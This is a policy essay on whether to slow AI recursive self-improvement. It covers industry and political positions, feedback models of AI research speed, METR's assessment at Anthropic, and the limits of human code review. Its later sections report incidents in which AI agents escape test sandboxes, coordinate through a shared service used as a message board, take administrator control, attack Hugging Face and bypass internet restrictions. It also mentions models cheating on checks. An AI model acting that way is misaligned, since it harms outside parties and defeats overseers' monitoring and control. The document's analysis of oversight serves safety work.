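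Whether incumbents gain depends on the rule. A waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier slows whoever is ahead and gives smaller companies time to catch up. A limit on capability would favor incumbents. A challenger that reached the limit would have to stop at the same level as the leaders, who would already have the customers, and then pay for an expensive demonstration of safety. Regulators could reduce this advantage by publishing the tests and helping smaller companies with the cost.

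China's version of the complaint is harder to answer. Amodei would combine a slowdown with restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, so that the United States and its allies stayed ahead. That may reassure the US government, but it gives China little reason to accept a slowdown meant to keep it behind.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be, so approving models one at a time could let companies continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". This is a serious objection to thresholds that depend on a regulator's judgement, but a weaker one to a simple delay, which doesn't certify that anything is safe.

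### Agreements between competitors

Amodei concedes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The difficulty is probably antitrust law, which in the United States forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are particularly suspicious of agreements to limit output, and a safety motive may not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that such bidding would endanger public safety.

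The antitrust risk depends on what companies agree to do. Anthropic can delay its own training run without asking anyone, and OpenAI can publish its perplexity figures. Rivals can generally also lobby together for a law. A shared safety standard is probably defensible if companies remain free to compete in how they meet it. A promise by the leading companies not to train a stronger model before a certain date would carry the most risk, and it is also the agreement that matters most here.

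Congress could remove the problem by requiring the delay or exempting an agreement from antitrust law. Amodei wants legislation, but he also thinks companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime because laws take time to pass. As long as Trump opposes a slowdown, companies can't count on official protection for a joint pause, and the legally safest steps are those each company takes alone.

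## The case against special limits

Some people think the steps each company takes alone are enough. They oppose a ban, a licence or an agreed slowdown for AI that improves itself, for two reasons. President Trump, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta think fast progress is too valuable to hold back. A second group, mostly researchers and writers, thinks "recursive self-improvement" misdescribes what AI companies are doing. Either group could be right even if the other is wrong.

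### Speed as a national interest

Trump answered Amodei's September essay within days, blaming "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). On 19 September he promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry and suggested that AI might eventually make up 25% of US GDP (Hindustan Times, *Trump doubles down on AI push amid industry-wide slowdown calls*). Ten days later, on the day he signed the voluntary White House accord, he described a race with China in which there is no "second place". He saw little reason to cooperate while the United States was ahead, asking, "Why would I want to do anything?" (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*).

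Trump's allies are also suspicious of the companies' motives. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from newer rivals. Trump said that strong regulation would bankrupt the companies asking for it, but the same rule is unlikely to both protect and bankrupt them. Sacks has a better argument that a company frightened by its own unreleased models can slow down by itself, and should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Amodei answers that rivals would overtake it.

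Huang wants the United States to go "as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else", as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. He calls the choice between speed and safety false. In January 2026 he had argued that pessimism deters the investment that would make AI safer, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* (2026). Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI and Anthropic, so he has a commercial reason to oppose a slowdown. His argument may still be sound.

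He also points to failed predictions. According to the Chinese news site DoNews, at the All-In Summit technology conference on 14 September he mentioned forecasts that AI would replace radiologists within five years and write 90% of code within six to 12 months. The forecast about code seems to have been premature rather than wrong, at least at Anthropic, where Claude now writes about 90% of the code. Bad forecasts about jobs are a reason to distrust confident dates, but they are much weaker evidence about whether people could lose control of an AI system.

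Zuckerberg is more worried about who controls AI than about how fast it develops. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he argues that people are safest when many of them have powerful AI and can check one another. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he says, they could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would work better than they do now. He thinks restricting what individuals can do with AI leads towards centralised power, and so towards the danger the restrictions are supposed to prevent.

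### What a year of delay might cost

All three men think AI will bring very large benefits. Zuckerberg and his wife began funding disease research with the goal of helping scientists cure or prevent all diseases by the end of the century, and he expects AI to make this possible much sooner. If he is right, people will die because of any delay.

Suppose, for example, that AI research without human supervision would lead to treatments that save two million lives a year. A rule that delays this research by a year would also delay every resulting discovery by a year, so the world would lose a year of benefits, or two million lives. The loss would be the same whether the treatments would have arrived in 2030 or 2040.

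That calculation assumes that the research is certain to succeed, that nothing else could produce the same treatments, and that each day of delay in the laboratory delays patients' treatment by a day. Relaxing those assumptions means multiplying the two million by the chance of success, the share of the treatments that requires unsupervised research, and the share of the delay that reaches patients.

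| Assumption | Most favourable to speed | Less favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Lives the treatments save each year | 2 million | 2 million |
| Chance that the research succeeds | 100% | 50% |
| Share that needs unsupervised AI research | 100% | 20% |
| Share of the delay that reaches patients | 100% | 50% |
| Lives lost to a one-year delay | 2 million | 100,000 |

The figures in the last column are also invented, but there are reasons to expect each to be below 100%. Supervised AI could make some of the same discoveries. Clinical trials also take years however quickly a model finds a drug, so if trials are the bottleneck, a short delay in the research may do patients little harm.

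The argument about growth works the same way. If AI came to provide 25% of a $30 trillion economy, delaying all of it by a year would cost up to $7.5 trillion. The true loss would be smaller, because some of that output would replace things people would have produced anyway.

Amodei has a partial answer. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying that companies are using "maybe only 5% or 10%" of the value the technology could provide even if it stopped improving. That would leave room for at least a tenfold gain from existing models while new ones were delayed. His figure is a guess, and existing models can't make discoveries that require better ones. But it suggests that the third row of the table should be well below 100% in the near term.

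Even 100,000 deaths would be terrible, and supporters of a slowdown should acknowledge that, but they can weigh those deaths against the danger that the delay might avert. About eight billion people are alive today, so a year's delay that led to two million deaths would still save lives on average if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than one in 4,000. If the delay led to 100,000 deaths, the threshold would be one in 80,000. For someone who accepts the 10% estimate that MIRI's drafters cite, even the delay that led to two million deaths would need to remove only a four-hundredth of the danger.

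The harm from delay therefore justifies going fast only if the danger is negligible or waiting would not reduce it. Huang and Trump take the first position. Zuckerberg comes closer to the second, since he warned in his essay that slowing American releases by even a month could seriously damage the country's lead and help foreign models, according to Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg*.

Huang's complaint that people make up the odds of extinction applies here, because nobody can measure a reduction of one in 4,000. A method that bases the decision on such small numbers could justify almost any delay. So supporters of a slowdown need to show that waiting makes models safer, which they could do by testing safeguards before and after a delay.

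### Customers, courts and tests before release

None of these men wants AI free of all controls. Trump would rely on the "already existing Criminal and Civil Justice System". Huang also prefers existing laws to new ones for AI, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says there is a “0% chance AI will end the world by 2030”*. He thinks a company should stop when it finds a product unsafe. Kiến Thức's Vietnamese report *Jensen Huang nói AI đã bước vào kỷ nguyên siêu trí tuệ* adds that he accepts independent evaluation and checks similar to an audit.

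Zuckerberg expects customers to reject agents that don't do what they ask, and companies to be careful because they are liable for harm (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). He supports a larger and more varied group of independent evaluators and wants developers to let the government review partly trained models. He says Meta devotes most of its computing to serving people instead of "racing towards recursive self-improvement". MyJoyOnline reports that Meta's independent directors would approve its safety criteria for releasing models.

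His best evidence is that Meta delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety, without asking anyone else to wait. That shows a company can stop by itself when it wants to. But Meta's delay was longer than the one-month delay he warns about, which weakens his warning. He could reply, correctly, that one company's delay harms the country less than a rule covering every company. But then the harm depends on how widely a rule applies, and a narrow rule might be acceptable.

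It is hard to tell what would change Huang's mind. In August he said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. By mid-September he put the risk that AI would end the world by 2030 at zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from evidence, no evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero. Huang presumably means that the risk is too small to matter, so his August condition is probably a better guide to what would change his mind.

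OpenAI seems to have met that condition when it paused training its most capable models in September, and Huang could say that it did just what he recommends. His view would be weaker if a company found a serious fault and kept going because it feared its rivals, or if engineers traced the cause of a failure and still couldn't prevent the next one. Zuckerberg's would be weaker if a company's agents repeatedly broke into other people's systems and the company lost few customers and paid little in damages. Trump's position is harder to test against evidence, because he has called the warnings a hoax and his argument from America's lead doesn't depend on how dangerous the technology is.

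### Whether there is a "self" that improves

Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun notes that models have helped build models for years, though his point is about the concept of self-improvement, not regulation. He told Associated Press reporters in the Los Angeles Times that researchers such as OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy had long experimented with having models train and improve new ones. The results were minor improvements without big creative leaps.

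Huang agrees that the process is not mysterious. According to Wallstreetcn, another Chinese news site, he told the All-In Summit that recursive self-improvement is a set of familiar techniques, including reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data. He said some people had "weaponised" the term to suggest a process spiralling out of control.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) attributes many recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which software checks each answer automatically. This works well for code because a program either passes its tests or fails them. He argues that these gains don't show that models are getting better at choosing what to investigate, which software can't check automatically.

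Salvaggio compares a closed loop of improvement to a microphone placed too near a loudspeaker, where the same sound circulates until it becomes noise. Many agents running at once are copies with the same training, so they tend to settle on the same tasks and ideas, but continued improvement would need variety. He also asks what the "self" in self-improvement is, since something has to supply the signal that one version is better than another, and something has to change that signal when it stops being useful.

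He relies on an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, who gave agents research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had to design, run and interpret a study, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents managed the engineering but failed at the research. They didn't use feedback well or abandon approaches that clearly weren't working. The experiment had only two case studies, so it can't show how often agents fail.

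Anthropic's April experiment fits Salvaggio's account surprisingly well, because its agents succeeded at a problem that people had already written a scoring rubric for. But much of AI development can be scored, for example by how well a model predicts text or how much computing a training run uses. Agents could greatly speed up that part while people still chose the direction.

The word "self" can also make it harder to see who is responsible. People at Anthropic chose the April problem and paid for the computing, and a court or regulator would need to question them, but saying that Claude improves itself leaves them out. Lawmakers might also spend years defining a threshold for self-improvement while neglecting harm that AI already does. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, supports regulating dangerous applications while letting fundamental technology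 advance as quickly as possible. Someone who accepts this view could keep product rules, computer-crime law and liability for the company, and drop only the special rule for self-improvement.

Repeating the NeurIPS test on many more papers would be a fair check on the doubts about research. If new agents chose sound methods, gave up failing ones and produced results that the papers' authors accepted, Salvaggio's main evidence would no longer hold. It would be even more persuasive if several generations of models kept improving after people stopped supplying goals and scores.

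### Harm before release

Supporters of limits can reply that most of these ordinary controls take effect too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, when no customer was using them. Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a security test, according to The Free Press Journal, although Google said the model stopped each time it identified the systems as real. Under Huang's rule, as reported by Wallstreetcn, a company may pursue self-improvement internally but must test what it releases. A test at release would have prevented none of these intrusions, and it would not stop a faulty model from building its successor.

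Customers can't help much at that stage either. They can reject an agent that visibly disobeys them, but a coding model that has learned to cheat on hidden checks may look excellent. Liability does apply before release, since a company may have to pay for damage its agents do to someone else's systems even if it isn't selling those agents. But liability only works for damage the company can pay for. Anthropic sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it went public, so it might in principle cover the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that Amodei fears from a botnet, but not a permanent loss of human control.

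The first group's best answer is that some of its controls start earlier. Evaluators can work inside a company during training, and Zuckerberg's plan would show the government partly trained models. If the law required that, it would be a special rule for AI, although it wouldn't have to slow anyone down. His larger argument is weaker for models that haven't been released. He thinks AI itself is among those that could gain too much power, and his remedy is to give everyone access to powerful models. But a company that uses each new model internally to build the next one may get far ahead of anything the public has, and defenders can't protect themselves with models they don't have.

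The second group can answer that the agents at Hugging Face were taking a security test, not building a successor. Stronger isolation and enforcement of existing computer-crime law would address such attacks directly. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the attack as proof of runaway self-improvement. Aguirre responds to the wider doubt by arguing that companies are now much closer to the big leaps that earlier experiments failed to produce, and he cites the growing share of research that Claude does at Anthropic.

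The sceptics' doubts are a much stronger argument against a cap on computing than against requiring a person to approve each new model, because that requirement would forbid only what they think can't work anyway.

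## How fast would AI development run without people in it?

Salvaggio doubts that AI research could get far in a closed loop, while Aguirre fears that people couldn't keep up with it. They disagree partly about speed, which determines how much a developer will have built on a faulty model before anyone finds the fault.

Suppose a developer's staff need eight weeks to find a fault in a model and agree to stop. If each model takes twenty weeks to produce its successor, roughly the 2024 pace implied by OpenAI's Critical threshold, they can stop before the successor is finished. At four weeks per model, the faulty model will already have led to two generations of successors, and at one week per model, eight. If people still control the computers, they can stop the process in all three cases, but at the fastest pace they will face models far more capable than the one they were investigating.

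AI might also help people find faults faster, so what matters is how long it takes to find and address a fault compared with how long it takes to build the next model. Addressing a fault includes work that AI can't easily speed up, such as getting managers, regulators or a court to act.

### The simplest model of feedback

Suppose people make an improvement of size 1 to an AI model. The better model helps produce a second improvement *g* times as large, which leads to a third *g* times as large as the second, and so on. The total is 1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + …, which equals 1/(1 − *g*) if *g* is below 1.

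If *g* is 0.5, the improvements are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the total is 1/(1 − 0.5), or 2. If *g* is 0.9, the total is 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. If *g* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit, because every round adds at least as much as the one before.

| *g* | Total after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 10 |
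| 1.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 6.1 | 15.9 | 57.3 | No limit |

AI progress can only be measured roughly, so after five rounds it would be hard to tell 0.9 from 1.1, even though a process at 0.9 is already slowing down and one at 1.1 never will. The table also shows rounds rather than months. Ten rounds would take almost four years at twenty weeks each, but only about nine months at four weeks each.

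In practice, people keep adding improvements. Suppose they do so at a steady rate, and each improvement leads AI to make another that is *g* times as large, which leads to another, and so on. If *g* is below 1, each human improvement eventually produces 1/(1 − *g*) times as much progress, so a *g* of 0.5 doubles the pace. But if the people then leave, progress fades, because each round is half the size of the one before. The process can keep going without them only if *g* is at least 1. A company could therefore see a large speed-up from AI and still depend completely on its researchers.

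### Diminishing returns

Real research doesn't have a fixed *g*. Easy discoveries tend to come first, and researchers need more than a better model. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out the conditions for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI would keep accelerating its own progress even if staff and computing power stopped growing.

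Cunningham and colleagues show that I. J. Good's intelligence explosion might not follow even if machines could design better machines, because each discovery can make the next one harder. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort.

Their test uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. They estimate that the efficiency of AI training methods and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that tripling the effort triples the efficiency. Tripling efficiency raises a model's score by about seven points. For the acceleration to continue, a model that scores seven points higher must therefore make research about three times as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point.

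They estimate the actual figure at about 9%. Engineers at Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the measured benefit of AI to engineers was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, seven points would not quite double research productivity, so each round would be weaker than the last. In the simple model, *g* would be about 0.56.

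The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say, and a lower one would leave AI further below the threshold. But the threshold could also be too high. They cite another estimate that the efficiency of AI development as a whole improves tenfold a year, not threefold. With that estimate, their formula gives a threshold of about 7%, below the 9% they think AI already provides. Their conclusion that AI is not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration is reasonable, but it depends on whether the threefold or the tenfold estimate is closer to the truth. They also think the benefit per point has been rising.

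### Shortages and delays

Cunningham and colleagues note that even a strong feedback loop can run short of human labour, data, or computing power for experiments, training and running the AI researchers. They also cite evidence that better methods help large training runs more than small ones. If so, a developer that kept finding better methods but added no computers would gain less and less from them.

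Progress might also come in spurts. Suppose training a model consists of two equally expensive processes, and AI makes one of them 50 times cheaper. The total cost falls by only 49%, because the other process still costs the same. Further work on the first process would save almost nothing, so progress would slow until AI could improve the second.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) expresses the same balance as a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for diseases. It is the gain in research productivity from an improvement in AI, multiplied by the fraction of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next model, and divided by how much harder the next improvement has become. If an improvement could make research 6% more productive, half of that gain reaches the next model, and the next improvement is 2% harder, the number is 6 × 0.5 ÷ 2,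 or 1.5, so small gains grow from one cycle to the next. If the next improvement were 4% harder, the number would be 0.75 and the gains would shrink.

People can be part of a process with a reproduction number above 1. In Burtsev's model, the number depends on how much of the gain gets through, so a company whose staff review AI's work efficiently might be above 1, while a fully automated one that produces a lot of faulty work might be below it. Whether people are involved therefore doesn't by itself determine whether progress is slow or explosive.

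Burtsev's most useful addition for policy is the delay before an improvement becomes part of a working model and can help with further research. If the reproduction number is *R* and the delay is τ, the growth rate of an extra gain can't exceed ln *R*/τ, however much money and computing a developer adds. With *R* at 1.5 and a delay of six months, the gain takes at least ten months to double. With a delay of four weeks, it could double in about seven weeks.

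This supports the waiting periods Amodei has proposed. If a developer with a four-week cycle had to wait another 60 days before using each new model in research, the shortest doubling time would rise from about seven weeks to about 21. The reproduction number would stay above 1, so the process would still be self-sustaining, but people would have three times as long to react. The benefit would be smaller if the developer could get around the wait by improving its older models.

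Neither paper establishes when any of this will happen. In Burtsev's scenarios, the time from broadly competent AI to much stronger AI ranges from 72 years with no feedback to less than six months with very strong feedback. He chose the numbers to show how the model behaves, and nobody has measured the most important ones. In every scenario, the acceleration eventually ends because improvements become too hard to find, but this could happen long after people can no longer supervise the process.

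### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence of the actual pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they saw data on training, computing and the performance of unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to the work and interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

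METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index to compare how fast the company's models improved before and after October 2025. It estimated that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

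The confidence interval covers only some of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, Anthropic would hardly have sped up. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate was 1.4. This might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress. It might also mean that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The results make it likely that Anthropic has sped up, but they don't establish that it has doubled its pace.

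METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. That is a little under 40% of the new pace, so the estimate doesn't mean that AI does 80% of the research. The amount of computing was still growing, though no faster than before, so METR's result can't show how fast Anthropic would progress with a fixed supply of computers, which is the case that Cunningham and colleagues' test is about. Cunningham works at METR, so the two sources aren't entirely independent.

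METR saw no evidence that shortages of computing, data or ideas for better methods would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. This is evidence against an imminent stall in AI development. But METR isn't confident in its finding, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the finding.

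METR says its main estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index relies on tasks that are easy to check, and AI may be improving faster at those than at research as a whole. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. But progress could accelerate further as AI takes over more kinds of research.

If the pace really has doubled, people already have less time to review each advance. During an eight-week safety review, Anthropic would now make as much progress as it used to make in sixteen weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company finished training three unreleased models between July and October. The models may not have been a full generation apart, but staff had little time to study one before the next was ready.

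### A faster trend or a single jump

Anthropic had given lower figures in its system cards, the technical and safety reports that accompany its models. In the card for Claude Opus 5.5, it estimated that development was at least 1.5 times as fast as before, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi). In the card for Haiku 5.5, it estimated 1.7 times. Anthropic had said in a public report in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", as quoted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). None of these figures amounts to a sustained doubling, and people disagree about whether METR's newer estimate crosses the threshold in Anthropic's policy.

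The estimates from the Haiku card and METR differ mainly because METR included models that Anthropic hadn't released. thezvi, who expects rapid acceleration, admits that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have seen one jump, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, and otherwise steady progress.

A one-time jump in progress and a faster trend can look the same over one year. Suppose a company's models normally gain 15 points a year, and a new technique adds another 10. The models gain 25 points that year, so progress seems to be about 1.7 times as fast. If this was a one-time jump, they gain 15 again the next year. If the trend has changed, they gain at least another 25. METR's data from unreleased models favour a faster trend, but data from several more models would make the case much stronger, especially if the models came from more than one company.

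thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He is right to take the possibility seriously, since METR's own staff had not expected so much acceleration. But the extrapolation assumes that faster progress on well-specified tasks will soon give AI the judgement to run the whole process. METR didn't measure that.

### Why 52 times faster code doesn't mean 52 times faster research

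Anthropic reports a much more dramatic result from a test it runs whenever it releases a model. Anthropic gives Claude code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

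This is strong evidence that Claude has become very good at a kind of work that AI developers need. But Anthropic sets the goal and the measure of success in advance, so Claude doesn't have to decide what is worth improving or whether a result can be trusted. The human benchmark also covers at most a day's work, and a researcher with a month might do much better. Even in real training, a 52-fold improvement to half of the work would only make the whole about twice as fast, because the other half would still take as long as before.

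Staff estimates of their own productivity are also high. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. By October, the average in informal Slack polls was about 12 times for the company's best internal model, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If that model scored only four points higher than Mythos 5 on Epoch's index, a doubling would pass Cunningham and colleagues' 15% threshold.

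METR considers the October polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. In the same review, METR warned that AI could greatly accelerate research well before fully automating it, which is a reason not to dismiss the polls altogether.

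Some researchers have tried to get a firmer estimate from the amount of code that engineers produce. Kwa (2026), of METR, argues that an eightfold rise in code per person implies that AI coding agents have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with his modelling. His estimate also concerns individual researchers, who may spend the time they save waiting for computers to run their experiments.

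### What would change without people

All of this evidence comes from companies where people still direct the research. According to Sam McCandlish's summary of METR's findings, quoted by ETV Bharat, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic's researchers mostly use Claude as an assistant, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

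Removing people could make AI research much faster, and a company gains more from not waiting for them as AI gets better at its part of the work. Suppose a round of research takes twenty working days, five of which people spend choosing experiments and checking results. Removing the people would make the round a third faster. If AI became ten times as fast at the other fifteen days' work, the round would take six and a half days with people and one and a half without them, so removing them would make it more than four times as fast.

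But the rest of the work may be useful only because of those five days. If models chose experiments so badly that only one round in five achieved anything, a useful round would take seven and a half days on average, which is slower than keeping the people. The NeurIPS experiment suggests that current models do choose experiments badly.

We can't tell from a doubled pace which effect would be larger. In the simple model, a *g* of 0.5 would double the pace while people still contribute, but progress would fade if they left. The doubling could also be the early stage of a process with a *g* above 1, which would continue without them. Burtsev makes the more general point that progress can be rapid without self-amplification, and that self-amplification can begin too slowly for anyone to notice.

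A more direct test would give two groups of AI agents the same small model, the same computing power and several rounds to improve it. Researchers would direct one group and leave the other alone, then compare how much each round contributed to the next. They could do this on isolated computers with models too weak to be dangerous. The result might not hold for frontier models, but it would at least measure what happens when people stop taking part.

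## Can people supervise work they no longer do?

Researchers who direct AI agents also have to check the agents' work, and they don't read any faster than they did before. Suppose an engineer used to read every change to her company's code. If output per engineer rises eightfold, as Anthropic reports, and she spends the same number of hours reading, she can read an eighth of the changes. At 45 times the old output, roughly the figure Anthropic later gave investors, she can read about 2%.

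A worker who now writes less can spend more of her day reading, but this can raise her output only so far. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the limit. If a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. Suppose writing took 80% of her time and reading took 20%. If writing becomes eight times as fast and she still reads everything, her output rises by a factor of 1/(0.2 + 0.1), or about 3.3. Even if writing took no time, her output could rise only fivefold.

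Review becomes the bottleneck because it is the part that hasn't sped up. This engineer could not increase her output eightfold without reading less of it. Anthropic's figures make it likely that people there read each change less closely than they used to. The figures don't prove that anyone has stopped reading, because lines of code exaggerate the gain and the company's engineers may have started out spending less time on reading than she did.

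### Fewer comments on more code

The public evidence comes mostly from open-source projects, where anyone can see who reviewed what. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares code review at 224 organisations in early 2024 with review in the nine months to June 2026. The median regular contributor who showed signs of using AI submitted about three times as much code by the end. Reviewers' comments per line on AI-assisted changes fell to 36% of the 2024 rate.

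With three times as much code and a comment rate at 36% of its old level, reviewers write about 1.1 times as many comments as before. So they seem to be giving about as much attention as before but spreading it over far more code. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover somewhat different sets of changes. AI-written code might also need fewer comments, although the comment rate on changes with no sign of AI also fell, to 46% of its old level.

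People still formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, about the same share as in 2024. A company that tracked only whether someone had signed off would therefore have noticed little. The exception was a group of 42 accounts that used automation to submit changes in bulk. People reviewed about half of those changes in 2024 but fewer than 30% by 2026, or around 40% counting only projects that were active throughout.

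Researchers at the leading companies describe something similar. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." He thinks researchers are losing the ability and the will to take real ownership of work that models do.

A company in this position can read a sample of the work, have AI do the reading, or slow the work down enough for people to follow it.

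Sampling is good at finding faults that recur. If ten changes contain the same kind of fault and an engineer reads a random eighth of all changes, she will see at least one of the ten with probability 1 − (7/8)¹⁰, or about 74%. If there is only one bad change, she will miss it seven times in eight. Sampling is therefore weakest when a single mistake can do serious harm. For example, one change to how a training run scores a model's attempts could be enough to teach the model to cheat.

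Slowing the work lets people read all of it, but the engineer in the example would then produce only 3.3 times her old output while her rivals produced eight times theirs. Developers have mostly chosen to automate supervision instead. They use AI to review code and monitor agents, and they call in a person when something looks wrong. Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 give the best record of how well this works.

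### Six weeks of warnings

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), an internal team had noticed more than six weeks earlier, in late May, that an agent was exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and found that agents were using a shared internal service as a message board. The on-call responders advised that the evaluation didn't need to be stopped. A second alert followed on 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage of the service. Responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it, and OpenAI took it offline and repaired it. The leaders in charge of the response didn't realise how much the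 agents were coordinating, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data had been affected. OpenAI began to suspect its agents only after another alert on 19 July, and connected them to the attack on 20 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI was unaware of the breach for about a week.

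OpenAI stopped the active evaluations soon after the alert of 19 July. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models, but on 29 July they found another version running and shut it down too. A company can't stop a model quickly unless it knows everywhere the model is running.

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It also left off many of the protections its public products have, to measure the most the models could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports a later test in which the software and instructions that accompany ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Developers need to know what a model can do without such protections, but testing this means removing the protections when developers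 understand the model least.

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the company improved the system using what it learned from investigating this incident, so the claim is weak evidence of how well it would catch something new. Staff had also received two alerts before the attack. In June they discovered the message board but decided the evaluation could continue. An earlier alert would have helped only if the people who received it had understood it.

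The incident also shows how quickly agents can produce more than people can read. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work by three outside investigators on OpenAI's premises. The agents had sent about 70,000 messages. Reading them all at a minute each would take nearly 1,170 hours, and three people working eight-hour days have 144 hours in six days. The investigators could not have read everything themselves, even after the event, when they knew what to look for.

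Other developers besides OpenAI have this problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta said within weeks that their own models had broken into real systems during pre-release tests.

### An alert in 15 minutes

By September, OpenAI's monitoring was much faster. On 20 September, an agent in a training run was trying to identify a person from clues in a blog post. It wasn't supposed to have access to the live internet, but it found a gap in the restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

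The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that this caused confusion about whether the run should have stopped, and that staff ended it manually about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert.

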